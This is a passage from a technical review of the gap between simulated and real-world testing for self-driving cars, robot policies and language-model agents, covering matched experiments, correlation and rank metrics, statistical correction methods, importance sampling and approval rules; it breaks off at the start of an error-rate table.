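The experiment by Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco comes closer to truly matched runs, because the same trained software drove in every set-up. One agent was a neural network, trained on real driving, that steered directly from the camera image. The other was a modular program that detected obstacles by lidar and planned a path around them. Both had to stay on the track and avoid two obstacles. On the easy course the obstacles stood on straight sections, and on the hard course one stood in a bend and the other just after it. A third course was in an unfamiliar room.

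| Runs that ended in failure | Real test | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, hard course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar program, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar program, hard course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
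| Lidar program, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |

For the same network, the pure simulation gave false alarms in every run on the hard course and false confidence in every run in the new room. The false alarms probably occurred because the network was trained on real images, and the simulated track looked different from them. In the new room, the changed background made the real images differ from the training images too, but the simulated room evidently lacked whatever caused the network's errors.

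Putting a real car into the loop did not help the camera network on the hard course, because the network still received simulated images. Mixed reality, which kept the real images, gave the right number of failures in all six rows.

With so few runs, if the lidar program had the same failure rate in simulation and reality, a split as uneven as four failures against none in eight runs each would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Four failures in eight runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 16% to 84%, so the equal counts for mixed reality do not show that it reproduces the real failure rate. The five false alarms against five clean real runs are much harder to explain by chance.

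To find out why the lidar program failed, the researchers bypassed its obstacle detection and gave the planner the exact positions of the obstacles. The program then completed all eight real runs and all eight simulated runs on the hard course. The Fréchet distance between the real and simulated paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. The simulated lidar had hidden the failures because it was too good.

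The vehicle model was also clearly wrong, with a turning circle 45% too small, but this did not change the test result because the control program could correct for it. Late detection of an obstacle did change the result. On a faster or heavier car, errors in the vehicle model might matter more than late detection. The researchers point out that their car does not reproduce the suspension or mass distribution of a full-size vehicle, and that their simulator's modest graphics may have enlarged the gap.

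### Why a realistic image does not settle the verdict

Many image errors, such as a slightly wrong shade of blue in the sky, don't change the agent's actions, and even a changed action may not change the test result. In their review, Lambertenghi and colleagues describe this as a causal chain in which each step needs its own evidence. However, a small timing error can reverse the result when the car only just stops in time.

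The images from the small car show that a similarity measure can miss the part of an image that matters most. The structural similarity index compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images and is 1 if they are identical. For images with obstacles, it was 0.21 between pure simulation and reality, and 0.93 between mixed reality and reality. Much of that improvement comes from using images that are mostly real photographs.

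The virtual obstacles matched less well. The researchers compared the real and virtual outlines by dividing the area they shared by the total area they covered. The result was 0.81 for one obstacle at 40 cm, but only 0.29 for two obstacles at 160 cm. An obstacle at that distance fills a small part of the image, so it has little effect on an average over all pixels, but the agent needs its position to steer around it.

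A simulated test could also mislead even if its images were perfect. If the virtual pedestrians wait for every car, the test won't show how the agent responds to one who doesn't. Establishing that simulated and real-world tests give the same verdicts requires comparing those verdicts directly.

### When simulators disagree with each other

Testers without access to a real car can at least compare one simulator with another. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) repeated tests of a driver-assistance system that used a camera to detect pedestrians in PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, two commercial simulators that model the physics of vehicles and sensors. *Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two simulators gave inconsistent results, both in whether the system violated its safety requirements and in how it behaved.

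If two simulators give different results for the same test, at least one of them must be wrong. Matching results are some evidence that both are right, but not proof, because the simulators might share a mistake, such as using the same simple tyre model or leaving out reflections from a wet road.

Biagiola and colleagues propose using such simulators together as "digital siblings". They generated winding roads for BeamNG and for a simulator from the online school Udacity, ran every road in both, and grouped the roads by features such as the number of bends and the sharpest curve. For each group, they multiplied the failure probabilities from the two simulators, so the product is high only if the agent often fails in both.

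As a reference they used the digital twin of the small car, so the experiment measured agreement with a third simulator and not with reality. The measure was the correlation coefficient, which is 1 if two quantities lie on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship:

| Correlation with the twin's failure probability | BeamNG | Udacity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2, simulated images | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
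| Chauffeur, simulated images | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Epoch, simulated images | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| DAVE-2, realistic images | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Chauffeur, realistic images | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Epoch, realistic images | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch are neural networks that keep a car in its lane. In the lower three rows, another network translated every simulated image into a more realistic one, and the driving networks had been trained on such images. The combination was better than either simulator alone in four of the six rows, though sometimes only slightly.

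All the correlations with the twin were lower with realistic images except for one of Epoch's, so better-looking images did not guarantee better agreement. Realism may not have caused the drop, because the networks in the lower rows also drove better, completing 95% of a set of test roads in the twin instead of 69%, and rare failures are harder to predict.

Multiplying the probabilities reduces false alarms because a failure found by only one simulator is discarded, but this is dangerous in a safety test. If one simulator has unrealistically good brakes and the other has realistic ones, the failures appear only in the second, and the product removes them. The product also isn't an estimate of the real failure probability. If two simulators gave collision probabilities of 0.2% and 1.0% at the kerb, the product would be 0.002%, far below either. Taking the higher of the two values would be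 safer but would produce more false alarms.

### What researchers have measured so far

The October 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues shows that little of this research compares verdicts. Of its 235 studies, 179 (76%) try to reduce the gap, and 56 only measure it. In all, 132 include a direct or matched comparison of simulation with reality. They most often compare the sensor data or the output of the perception software (107 studies) or the vehicle's behaviour (96). Only 37 compare vehicle dynamics, and 34 compare safety outcomes such as collisions.

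A study would have to use metrics from several of the four families to trace an error from a camera image to a collision. Only 61 studies use metrics from at least two families, nine use at least three, and three use all four. Even those three may not have shown that one difference caused the next. Sixteen studies contain no substantive evaluation, and 15 of these propose a way to reduce the gap.

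Seven studies examine localization, the agent's estimate of its own position, but none addresses it as part of the gap between simulation and reality. A simulator can easily supply the exact position, while a real car between tall buildings may misjudge its position by a metre and drive closer to the kerb than planned. It is hard to judge whether this matters as much as errors in perception because nobody has set out to measure it.

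The review covers peer-reviewed papers in English since 2018, so it leaves out companies' unpublished measurements. It also counts publications without rating their quality. Many of the results would be hard for outsiders to check, because 188 of the 235 studies report no public code, data or other material.

### Success rates of robot policies

Robot arms that pick up cups or open drawers fail far more often than cars crash. A few dozen real trials therefore give a rough success rate, and researchers can compare the rates of several policies in simulation and reality. Let $R_i$ be the real success rate of policy $i$, $S_i$ its simulated rate, and $\bar R$ and $\bar S$ the averages over all policies. The correlation is

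$$r = \frac{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)(S_i-\bar S)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2\ \sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2}}.$$

Subtracting the averages and dividing by the spread removes any constant error and any constant factor. Correlation can therefore be perfect while every success rate is wrong:

| Policy | Real success rate | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% | 78% |
| 2 | 60% | 30% | 62% |
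| 3 | 40% | 20% | 18% |
| 4 | 20% | 10% | 42% |
| Correlation with reality | | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Average error | | 25 points | 12 points |

Simulator A halves every policy's real success rate, so its results have a correlation of 1 with the real rates. Simulator B is closer to the real rates on average but ranks policies 3 and 4 in the wrong order. Someone who wants to pick the best policy could use either simulator. A developer who must show a success rate of at least 75% before release would reject policy 1 based on A's results, although the policy meets the requirement.

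Overestimating success rates is more dangerous than underestimating them. A simulator that added 15 points to every real rate would also have a correlation of 1, but a policy with a real success rate of 60% would score 75% in simulation and pass.

Correlation also depends on which policies the researchers include. Suppose three good policies succeed in 70%, 72% and 74% of real trials, and in 74%, 70% and 72% of simulated trials, respectively. The correlation is −0.5. Adding a fourth policy that succeeds in 5% of both real and simulated trials raises the correlation above 0.99, although the simulator is no more useful for choosing among the three good ones.

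Researchers therefore often report a penalty for misranked policies as well, the mean maximum rank violation:

$$V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_j\ |R_i-R_j|\cdot m_{ij},$$

where $N$ is the number of policies and $m_{ij}$ is 1 if the simulator puts policies $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise. Each policy contributes its worst misranking, measured by the real difference in success. For simulator B, policies 3 and 4 contribute 20 points each and the others nothing, so $V$ is 10 points. For the three good policies and the hopeless one, $V$ is only 2.5 points, because confusing nearly equal policies costs little. Simulator A has a penalty of zero, so this measure does not detect wrong success rates either.

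The real rates also have sampling errors. Ten successes in 20 trials are consistent with a true rate between 27% and 73%, so an apparent misranking may be due to chance in the real trials. The method becomes impractical when failures are rare. The two cars in the previous section had real collision probabilities of 1.0% and 0.6%. A tester would need about 7,800 real runs with each car to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and the runs would include more than a hundred collisions in total.

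SIMPLER, a 2024 collection of simulated robot tasks for testing policies trained on real recordings, introduced this penalty and used it together with correlation. Because simulated images might confuse such policies, its developers laid the simulated arm and objects over a photograph of the real background. They also adjusted the simulated controller until replayed commands moved the simulated arm as they had moved the real one. By both measures, the simulated tests tracked the real ones well, but each task needed careful manual work.

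PolaRiS, from 2025, reduces that work by reconstructing the scene from a short video, with neural rendering methods that driving simulators also use. Before the test, its developers briefly train the policies on simulated data from other scenes, so that the remaining differences in appearance affect them less. This improves the correlation between simulated and real results, but the policy tested in the simulator then differs slightly from the one used on the real robot.

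In December 2025, Google DeepMind tested its Gemini Robotics policies in an adapted version of Veo, its video generation model. The model takes in the robot's planned movements and generates what the robot's cameras would show, and the policy reacts to those images. With image editing, the team could add unfamiliar objects or change the background without rebuilding the scene. They compared the results with real trials of several versions of the policy on a two-armed robot, and reported that the generated videos predicted which versions would do better and which changes to the scene would cause the most trouble. Because these predictions are rankings, a developer can use them to decide which version to try first on the real robot, but needs real trials to learn how often it will fail.

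## Drawing sound conclusions from an imperfect simulator

A few real trials can make a large number of simulated ones much more useful. A tester can use real measurements to widen the simulator's probabilities into ranges that include the true ones, or to correct the average of many simulated results. Importance sampling makes dangerous events more frequent in simulation, which reduces the number of runs needed to measure rare failures but does not correct errors in the simulator's model.

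### Widening the probabilities until they cover reality

The interval model of the kerb scene missed the real collision probability because its intervals came from simulator runs. Suppose the tester instead studies real pedestrians and real emergency stops, and concludes that $p$ lies between 0.005 and 0.03 and $q$ between 0.01 and 0.06. The collision probability rises with both, so the lowest and highest values give its range:

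$$1-(1-0.005 \times 0.01)^{10} \approx 0.0005, \qquad 1-(1-0.03 \times 0.06)^{10} \approx 0.018.$$

(If the scene ended as soon as the car had stopped once, the upper end would be 0.016.) The real value, 0.010, is inside this range. With a limit of 0.6%, the car now correctly fails. However, a much safer car would also fail if the evidence about it were equally imprecise.

To pass, a car needs upper limits for $p$ and $q$ whose product is at most 0.0006, such as 0.03 and 0.02. About 150 real emergency stops without a failure would support that limit for $q$ at 95% confidence, and footage from a kerbside camera could establish the limit for $p$ without endangering anyone. Showing the same thing with complete real scenes would take about 500 scenes without a collision. This comparison slightly favours the model, because two limits that each hold with 95% confidence are guaranteed only 90% confidence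 together. Correcting for this by raising each to 97.5% would take about 180 stops for $q$.

The calculation also depends on the structure of the model. Suppose people step out more often at dusk and the car detects them less reliably, so that $p$ and $q$ are 0.03 and 0.08 for half the time and 0.01 and 0.02 for the other half. The averages are still 0.02 and 0.05, but the risk per second is 0.0013 instead of 0.0010. To include this effect, the tester would have to add the light level to the model's state.

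### A measured allowance for each step

In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) measured how much to widen a model instead of relying on judgment. They put a robot in a random position, gave it a random command, and compared its state a moment later with the model's prediction from the same start. The size of the difference is the gap for that step. They took $N$ such measurements and used the largest gap as an allowance, $\Lambda$.

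We can judge how far to trust this maximum by applying the reasoning behind Kalra and Paddock's mileage formula to unusually large gaps instead of fatal failures. The allowance covers at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of all possible gaps with confidence $1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$.

The researchers tried the method on small wheeled robots at the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech, and on a four-legged robot. They modelled both as a unicycle, which has only a position and a heading. For the wheeled robots, 600 measurements gave $\Lambda = 0.198$, which covers 99.5% of gaps with 95% confidence. A set of 2,400 measurements was consistent with this. For the four-legged robot, they took 100 measurements, enough to cover 97% of gaps.

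They then added a random disturbance of up to $\Lambda$ to every simulated step. In this harsher simulator, they tried at least ten sets of control policies for each robot, which had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They kept those that, again with 95% confidence, would succeed in at least 99% of random scenarios. They ran the chosen policies on the real robots without further adjustment, and the policies succeeded in all 40 runs with the wheeled robots and all 10 with the four-legged one.

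These results are encouraging, but 40 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 7%, and 10 successes with one of up to 26%. The allowance, which combines position errors in metres with heading errors in radians, was also generous, at nearly twice the largest movement the wheeled robot's model permits in one step. A policy that copes with disturbances that large has a wide margin on the real robot.

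The formal guarantee of "99.5% with 95% confidence" is weaker than it sounds, because it applies to a single step. A run could last 200 steps, so if 0.5% of steps exceed the allowance, a full-length run will contain one such step on average. To cover all 200 steps with 99% probability, the allowance would have to hold in 99.995% of steps, which would take about 60,000 measurements to establish.

Another weakness is that the simulated disturbances are independent from one step to the next, so they largely cancel out. Along one direction, 200 random disturbances typically add up to about $8\Lambda$, while a robot that pulls left by the full $\Lambda$ at every step ends up $200\Lambda$ off course. Each of that robot's steps stays within the measured bound, but the simulated test would almost never include such a run. The worst-case calculation for interval models does include it, but its result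 is much wider.

The guarantee also applies only to the states and commands that the researchers sampled. If the policy brakes hard near obstacles but the measurements came mostly from gentle driving in open space, the gaps could be larger than those measured. Learned corrections like those of Lyons and colleagues can reduce the gap before anyone measures it, but the remaining error still needs a bound.

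### Correcting many simulated runs with a few matched ones

Prediction-powered inference starts from the results of whole runs, whereas bounds of this kind start from single transitions. It doesn't require the tester to know where the simulator is wrong. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many easily obtained predictions from a machine-learning program. In a test of an agent, the real trials are the measurements and the simulated results are the predictions.

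The tester needs $n$ matched runs, each with a real result $Y_i$ and a simulated result $f_i$ for the same scenario, and $N$ further scenarios that are only simulated, with results $\tilde f_j$. A result can be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, or any other score. The estimate of the real average is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \tilde f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - f_i).$$

Suppose a robot succeeds in 70% of the matched runs in reality, 80% of them in simulation, and 78% of thousands of further simulations. The estimate of its real success rate is 78% minus the 10-point gap between simulation and reality, or 68%. This is lower than the 70% measured in reality because the matched scenarios were slightly easier than average in simulation.

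If every scenario comes from the same distribution, the simulated averages in the two sums cancel, and the expected value of $\hat\mu$ is the real average. This holds even for a terrible simulator. The simulator's quality affects only how much the estimate varies from one test to another. The two sums use separate runs, so their variances add up:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_Y^2 + \sigma_f^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_f}{n},$$

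where $\sigma_Y^2$ and $\sigma_f^2$ are the variances of the real and simulated results and $\rho$ is the correlation between them in matched runs. With unlimited simulation, the first term disappears. If the two variances are also equal, what remains is $2(1-\rho)\sigma_Y^2/n$, while $n$ real trials alone would give $\sigma_Y^2/n$. At a correlation of 0.8, 50 matched runs are therefore worth $50/0.4 = 125$ real trials.

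Below a correlation of 0.5, this correction is worse than ignoring the simulator, because the simulated results add more variation than they remove. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) solves this by multiplying every simulated result by a weight $\lambda$. A weight of 0 uses only the real trials, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, because the simulated averages still cancel. With unlimited simulation, the variance is smallest at $\lambda = \rho\,\sigma_Y/\sigma_f$, where it equals $(1-\rho^2)\sigma_Y^2/n$. The 50 matched runs then give the same variance as $50/0.36$, or about 139, real trials alone.

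| Correlation in matched runs | Worth of 50 matched runs, $\lambda = 1$ | With the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 real trials | 50 |
| 0.3 | 36 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 67 |
| 0.8 | 125 | 139 |
| 0.95 | 500 | 513 |

For a limited number of simulations, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive the variance with the best weight as

$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}\left(1 - \frac{N}{N+n}\,\rho^2\right).$$

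With 450 additional simulations and a correlation of 0.8, the 50 matched runs are as informative as 118 real trials, which is most of what unlimited simulation could provide. Beyond that point, the tester gains more from improving the match between simulated and real runs than from running more simulations.

### What the correction saved in practice

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, used the method to test two policies for a robot arm that picks up objects. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a three-dimensional model of each from a single photograph. The first policy had learned from 200 demonstrations to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested whether it could handle other objects. The second, $\pi_0$, was a general-purpose robot policy that they had trained further on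 seven objects. They scored each trial from 0 to 1, with partial credit for grasping the object.

Both policies are sensitive to small changes in an object's position, and the tomato policy also makes random choices. To match simulated results with real ones, the researchers used the same random seed in simulation and in the real world, and replaced each single simulated run with the average of 20 runs from slightly different starting positions. They drew 60 matched results at a time and added as many as 700 more simulations for the tomato policy and about 2,100 for $\pi_0$.

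| Policy and test | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| $\pi_0$, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| $\pi_0$, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

For the tomato policy, the simulations narrowed the 90% confidence interval for the average score from 0.187 to 0.16. The variances alone would suggest a larger improvement, saving more than 40% of the real trials. Part of the gap is probably because Badithela and colleagues calculated intervals with a stronger guarantee, valid for any number of trials and any distribution of scores between 0 and 1.

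The last row leaves out the fourth starting position, which was the hard one. Failures were rare in the remaining trials, where $\pi_0$ had an average real score of 0.983. That left almost no variation for the simulator to predict, and its occasional failures happened with different objects from the real ones. Subtracting its results doubled the variance, so at $\lambda = 1$ the 60 matched results would have given an estimate only as precise as one from 29 real results alone.

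The simulated averages cancel only if the matched and additional scenarios come from the same distribution, but in this experiment they came from different collections of objects. With four starting positions, $\pi_0$ averaged 0.820 in simulation on the matched objects and 0.772 on the additional ones. The method treats this difference as chance and lowers its estimate of the real average from 0.825 to about 0.78. This adjustment is correct if the larger collection better represents the objects the robot will handle, and wrong if the 120 real objects do.

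Luo and colleagues, at NVIDIA, report much larger savings for driving. They reconstructed real drives with neural rendering and ran the same policy in the reconstructions. For 138 matched scenes at junctions, the correlation between real and simulated distance to the nearest vehicle was 0.995. Adding 781 simulations gave them the precision of 807 real scenes. The correlation may be so high partly because each simulated scene is a copy of a recorded one. If the car stays close to its recorded path, its distance from other traffic will be almost the same as in the recording, so the correlation is weak evidence of how well the simulator would predict a new manoeuvre.

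For their four-legged robot, the correlation between real and simulated errors in following a commanded speed was only 0.07, and 400 additional simulations reduced the variance of the estimate by less than 1%. The researchers then used 50 of their 200 matched runs to train a function that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62 but left only 150 matched runs for the estimate, so its variance fell by only about 6%.

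The two groups disagree about how to calculate the confidence interval. Luo and colleagues estimate the variance from the matched runs, which works well for large samples. Badithela and colleagues object that this estimate can be too low when there are few runs, so the interval may contain the true average less often than it should. In their experiments, the problem could get worse as the number of simulations increased. Safety testers have good reason to use the more cautious interval, even though it saves fewer trials.

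### Too few failures to correct

At the kerb, the simulated collision probability is 0.2% and the real one is 1.0%. More than half of all tests with 50 matched runs would have no collisions, simulated or real. Every difference $Y_i - f_i$ would then be zero, and the corrected estimate would remain at the simulator's 0.2%. The estimated variance of the correction would also be zero, so an interval based on it would be very narrow and would exclude the real 1.0%. A valid interval has to allow for differences that 50 runs can miss. At 95% confidence, the simulated and real outcomes could still differ in up to 6% of runs.

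Different failure rates also limit the possible correlation. Even if every simulated collision matched a real one, four out of five real collisions would have no counterpart in the simulator, and the correlation would be 0.45. With the best weight and unlimited simulation, each matched run would provide as much information as about 1.25 real ones. Even this gain requires the virtual pedestrian to step out at the same moment as the real one. If the simulator draws that moment independently, the correlation is zero.

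Luo and colleagues estimate averages of continuous quantities, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle, rather than the frequency of rare failures. They acknowledge that averages don't capture the tail of the distribution, which contains the collisions. For example, a car that usually stays 10 metres from the nearest vehicle but occasionally hits one can have a better average than a car that always stays 8 metres away.

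In the kerb scenario, the tester can instead start each matched run with the pedestrian already in the road. The real failure rate is then 5%, so 50 real stopping tests on a track, with a dummy as the pedestrian, should include two or three failures. The tester can use those failures to correct the simulated value of $q$.

### Sampling dangerous behaviour more often

Importance sampling changes how often the simulator produces dangerous events and then corrects for the change. In the kerb simulator, a collision happens in 0.02% of seconds, so the 96 collisions needed to measure that rate to within 20% take 480,000 simulated seconds. If the pedestrian steps out with probability 0.5 instead of 0.01, collisions occur in $0.5 \times 0.02$, or 1%, of seconds, and 96 of them take 9,600 seconds. Because step-outs are now 50 times too frequent, each collision is given a weight of $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$.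 Multiplying the 1% collision rate by this weight gives $0.01 \times 0.02 = 0.0002$ per second, the same rate as before.

For a run $\tau$ with many steps, let $\hat P(\tau)$ be its probability in the original simulator and $Q(\tau)$ its probability in the changed one. Each run gets the weight

$$w(\tau) = \frac{\hat P(\tau)}{Q(\tau)} = \prod_t \frac{\hat P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)}{Q(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)}.$$

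The average of the weights of failed runs, counting successful runs as zero, has the expected value

$$\sum_{\tau\ \text{fails}} Q(\tau)\,\frac{\hat P(\tau)}{Q(\tau)} = \sum_{\tau\ \text{fails}} \hat P(\tau),$$

which is the original simulator's failure probability. The changed simulator must give every failed run that was possible before a probability above zero. The tester may change only the surroundings, since changing the agent would mean testing a different one.

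Weighted runs become less informative as they get longer because each run's weight is a product of one factor per step. Suppose the changed simulator multiplies the weight by 0.9 or 1.1 at each step, with equal probability. After 600 steps, or one minute at ten steps per second, a few runs have very large weights and most have almost none, so roughly 390 weighted runs provide as much information as one ordinary run. If only ten of the 600 steps differ from the original simulator, weighting loses about 10% of the information.

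In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021), the surrounding cars mostly drive as they would in a model of ordinary traffic. At a few critical moments, a trained program makes one of them more likely to do something dangerous, such as cutting in front of the car under test. The researchers report that this greatly reduces the test miles needed and keeps the estimated accident rate unbiased.

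Training the surrounding cars is difficult because almost all of their training data is irrelevant to safety. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues remove the uncritical states from the data and connect the critical ones, so that the program learns only from safety-critical ones. They tested a real car running Autoware on motorway and urban test tracks, using mixed reality to add virtual traffic. They report that evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary traffic. At those rates, a test of 275 million miles would take only 2,750 to 275,000 miles.

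The best choice of dangerous events depends on the car being tested. A car with poor brakes is best tested with many sudden stops ahead of it, and a car with poor side vision with many cars cutting in. If the test traffic suits a different car, the result is still unbiased, but the test needs more runs. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) later applied dense reinforcement learning to adaptive test environments.

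### The traffic model's errors remain

The estimates in these experiments are unbiased with respect to the model of ordinary traffic, which supplies $\hat P$. If that model is wrong, importance sampling reaches the wrong answer with less simulation. At the kerb, 9,600 simulated seconds with frequent step-outs give the same 0.2% estimate as 480,000 ordinary seconds, but the real probability is 1.0%. Badithela and colleagues also warn that guarantees from importance sampling can be biased because the real distribution of environments is hard to model.

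A real car on a test track corrects part of this error. If its sensors respond to the virtual pedestrian as they would to a real one, it contributes the true $q$ of 0.05. But $p$ still comes from the simulation, so the estimate rises only to 0.5%, half the real value.

The weights do let the tester correct $p$ without running a new test. If the real $p$ turns out to be 0.02, the tester can reuse the recorded runs, replacing the factor $0.01/0.5$ with $0.02/0.5$ and adjusting the factors for the seconds in which the pedestrian stayed. If $p$ is known only to lie between 0.005 and 0.03, recalculating the weights for both ends gives a collision probability between 0.25% and 1.5% for the real car. This combines importance sampling with the widened ranges from the start of the section.

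A neural-network traffic model has no single number like $p$ to replace, so the factor missing from the weights is the ratio $P/\hat P$. A classifier can estimate this ratio, but it has to learn from dangerous moments, which are the rarest part of any recording. Reweighting also cannot recover collisions to which the traffic model assigns zero probability.

Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, choose test cases from a very large study of everyday driving instead of generating them from a traffic model. They look for cases that represent ordinary traffic and also cover dangerous extremes. The situations are therefore real, but if extreme cases are more common in the selection than on the road, a simple count of failures will overstate the failure probability, so the tester again has to weight the results.

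### What authorities ask of a simulator

Authorities that accept simulated tests as evidence ask the manufacturer to justify the simulator as well as the car. The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, calls this a credibility assessment. It covers what the simulation tools can do, how accurately they reproduce real data, whether their data and algorithms are sound, what training their users need, and whether they suit the intended test. The manufacturer also has to compare simulated results with physical tests and describe the remaining uncertainty. For each use, the manufacturer defines the measures and thresholds for the reality gap, and the approval authority reviews them. The regulation sets no general numerical limit.

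The United Nations now has similar rules. Its forum for vehicle regulations adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle regulations, lists them as UN Regulation 185, which includes passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and some light vehicles in its scope. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a parallel Global Technical Regulation, a type of regulation meant for countries such as the United States that do not use the UN's system of approvals.

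The UN Regulation's effective date is less clear. The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International reported that the regulation would enter into force in about a month, but countries usually have six months to object after the UN notifies them, which would mean early 2027.

The rules require a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Simulation, track tests and road tests contribute to it. The manufacturer must also keep monitoring vehicles in service. UN News (2026) reports that virtual testing tools must meet "strict credibility criteria". A draft guidance document explains how to assess the credibility of simulations but adds no new obligations.

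Published accounts of the UN rules mention no limit on how far simulated results may differ from real ones. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Sidley on the draft Global Technical Regulation, says the draft relies on safety assurance instead of explicit performance metrics and gives considerable weight to the credibility of tests.

A single limit on simulator error would be hard to choose. Suppose a regulator allowed an error of 10% in stopping distance, and a car that needs 15.1 metres to stop on the road stopped in 13.6 metres in the simulator. The error is harmless if a pedestrian is 30 metres ahead, but at 14 metres the simulated car stops in time and the real one doesn't. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore argue that evidence about a simulator must be judged against the particular claim it supports.

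A regulator could instead set a limit on the final result and require the manufacturer to include model error in it. In the kerb example, the manufacturer would have to show that the upper end of the widened range, 1.8%, is below the permitted risk. The flexible approach leaves more to judgement, because two manufacturers may choose different thresholds for the same kind of test. Approval then depends on whether the assessors have enough expertise and access to the matched runs to challenge those choices.

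## Simulated environments for software agents

A software agent is usually a language model, a neural network trained to produce text, with access to tools such as a web browser, a file system or a shop's order system. The state of its environment consists of the contents of these systems and what the user knows and wants. An action is a tool call or a message to the user. Like traffic, this setting can be described as a Markov decision process, where $P(s'|s,a)$ gives the probability of each response from a service and each answer from a person. For example, if the agent tries to cancel an order, the service might confirm, refuse because the parcel has already left, or not reply. A customer asked for the order number might give the wrong one or lose patience and leave.

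### Copied websites, model networks and simulated customers

An agent tested on a live website would place real orders, and the site would be different for the next agent. Testers therefore often copy a website or application onto their own server, fill it with invented customers and products, and restore the same data before every run. Parts of such a copy can be exact because it can run the same program as the original, whereas a driving simulator has to approximate how tyres behave with formulas.

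A simulated copy of a website mainly lacks other people's activity. On a real booking site, another customer may take the last seat while the agent is comparing prices, and the owner may redesign the page next month. Neither happens in a copy with a single user and fixed data.

Security tests use a simulated network of virtual computers, with accounts, files and known weaknesses, to measure how far an agent gets. The computers run real software, so they respond to commands much as real ones would. But if the simulation has no administrator who notices unusual activity, the agent may get further than it would in a company's network. It may also do worse, since a real network can contain mistakes that the testers didn't think to include.

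A model network also has to be closed, so that the agent's actions have no effect outside it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed evaluations in which a test environment that was meant to be closed had reached real organisations, so some of the transitions in those tests were real events.

τ-bench, a widely used test from 2024, evaluates customer service agents by having another language model play the customer. The simulated customer receives a written instruction, such as to return an air purifier, and chats with the agent. The agent can look up and change orders in a database but must follow the company's policies. A program then checks whether the database matches the expected result. The test has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, according to *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026).

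### Observation, action, transition and reward

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, divide the gap for such agents into the four parts that researchers already use for robots:

| Gap | What differs from the test | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | What the agent receives | Typing errors, irrelevant text, another language |
| Action | Which tools it can choose from | Several tools with similar names |
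| Transition | What follows a tool call | Timeouts, partial failures, incomplete replies |
| Reward | What counts as a good result | Delays and fees that the test ignores |

Their paper is a research agenda, not an experiment, but the division helps a tester decide what to repair.

A simulator in which every tool call succeeds immediately can't expose mistakes that agents make after a timeout. If the real service times out in 2% of calls, an agent that makes 20 calls per task will encounter at least one timeout in about a third of its tasks. When a call to place an order times out, the order may still have gone through, in which case an agent that simply repeats the call will buy the item twice.

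Liu and colleagues propose adding such faults to tests at adjustable rates. Even at the right rate, if the simulator draws every timeout independently, a second attempt succeeds 98 times out of 100, whereas in a real outage it usually fails too. Liu and colleagues also suggest learning a correction from real tool responses, by adapting the method that improved the NAO robot's walk.

Errors in tool calls are easy to assign to the wrong gap. Suppose a user writes in Chinese, and the agent picks the right tool but enters a city's name in Chinese characters where the service expects English. The call fails, although the agent understood the request. Liu and colleagues quote the following error rates from *Lost in Execution*, a 2026 study that two of them co-wrote:

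| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
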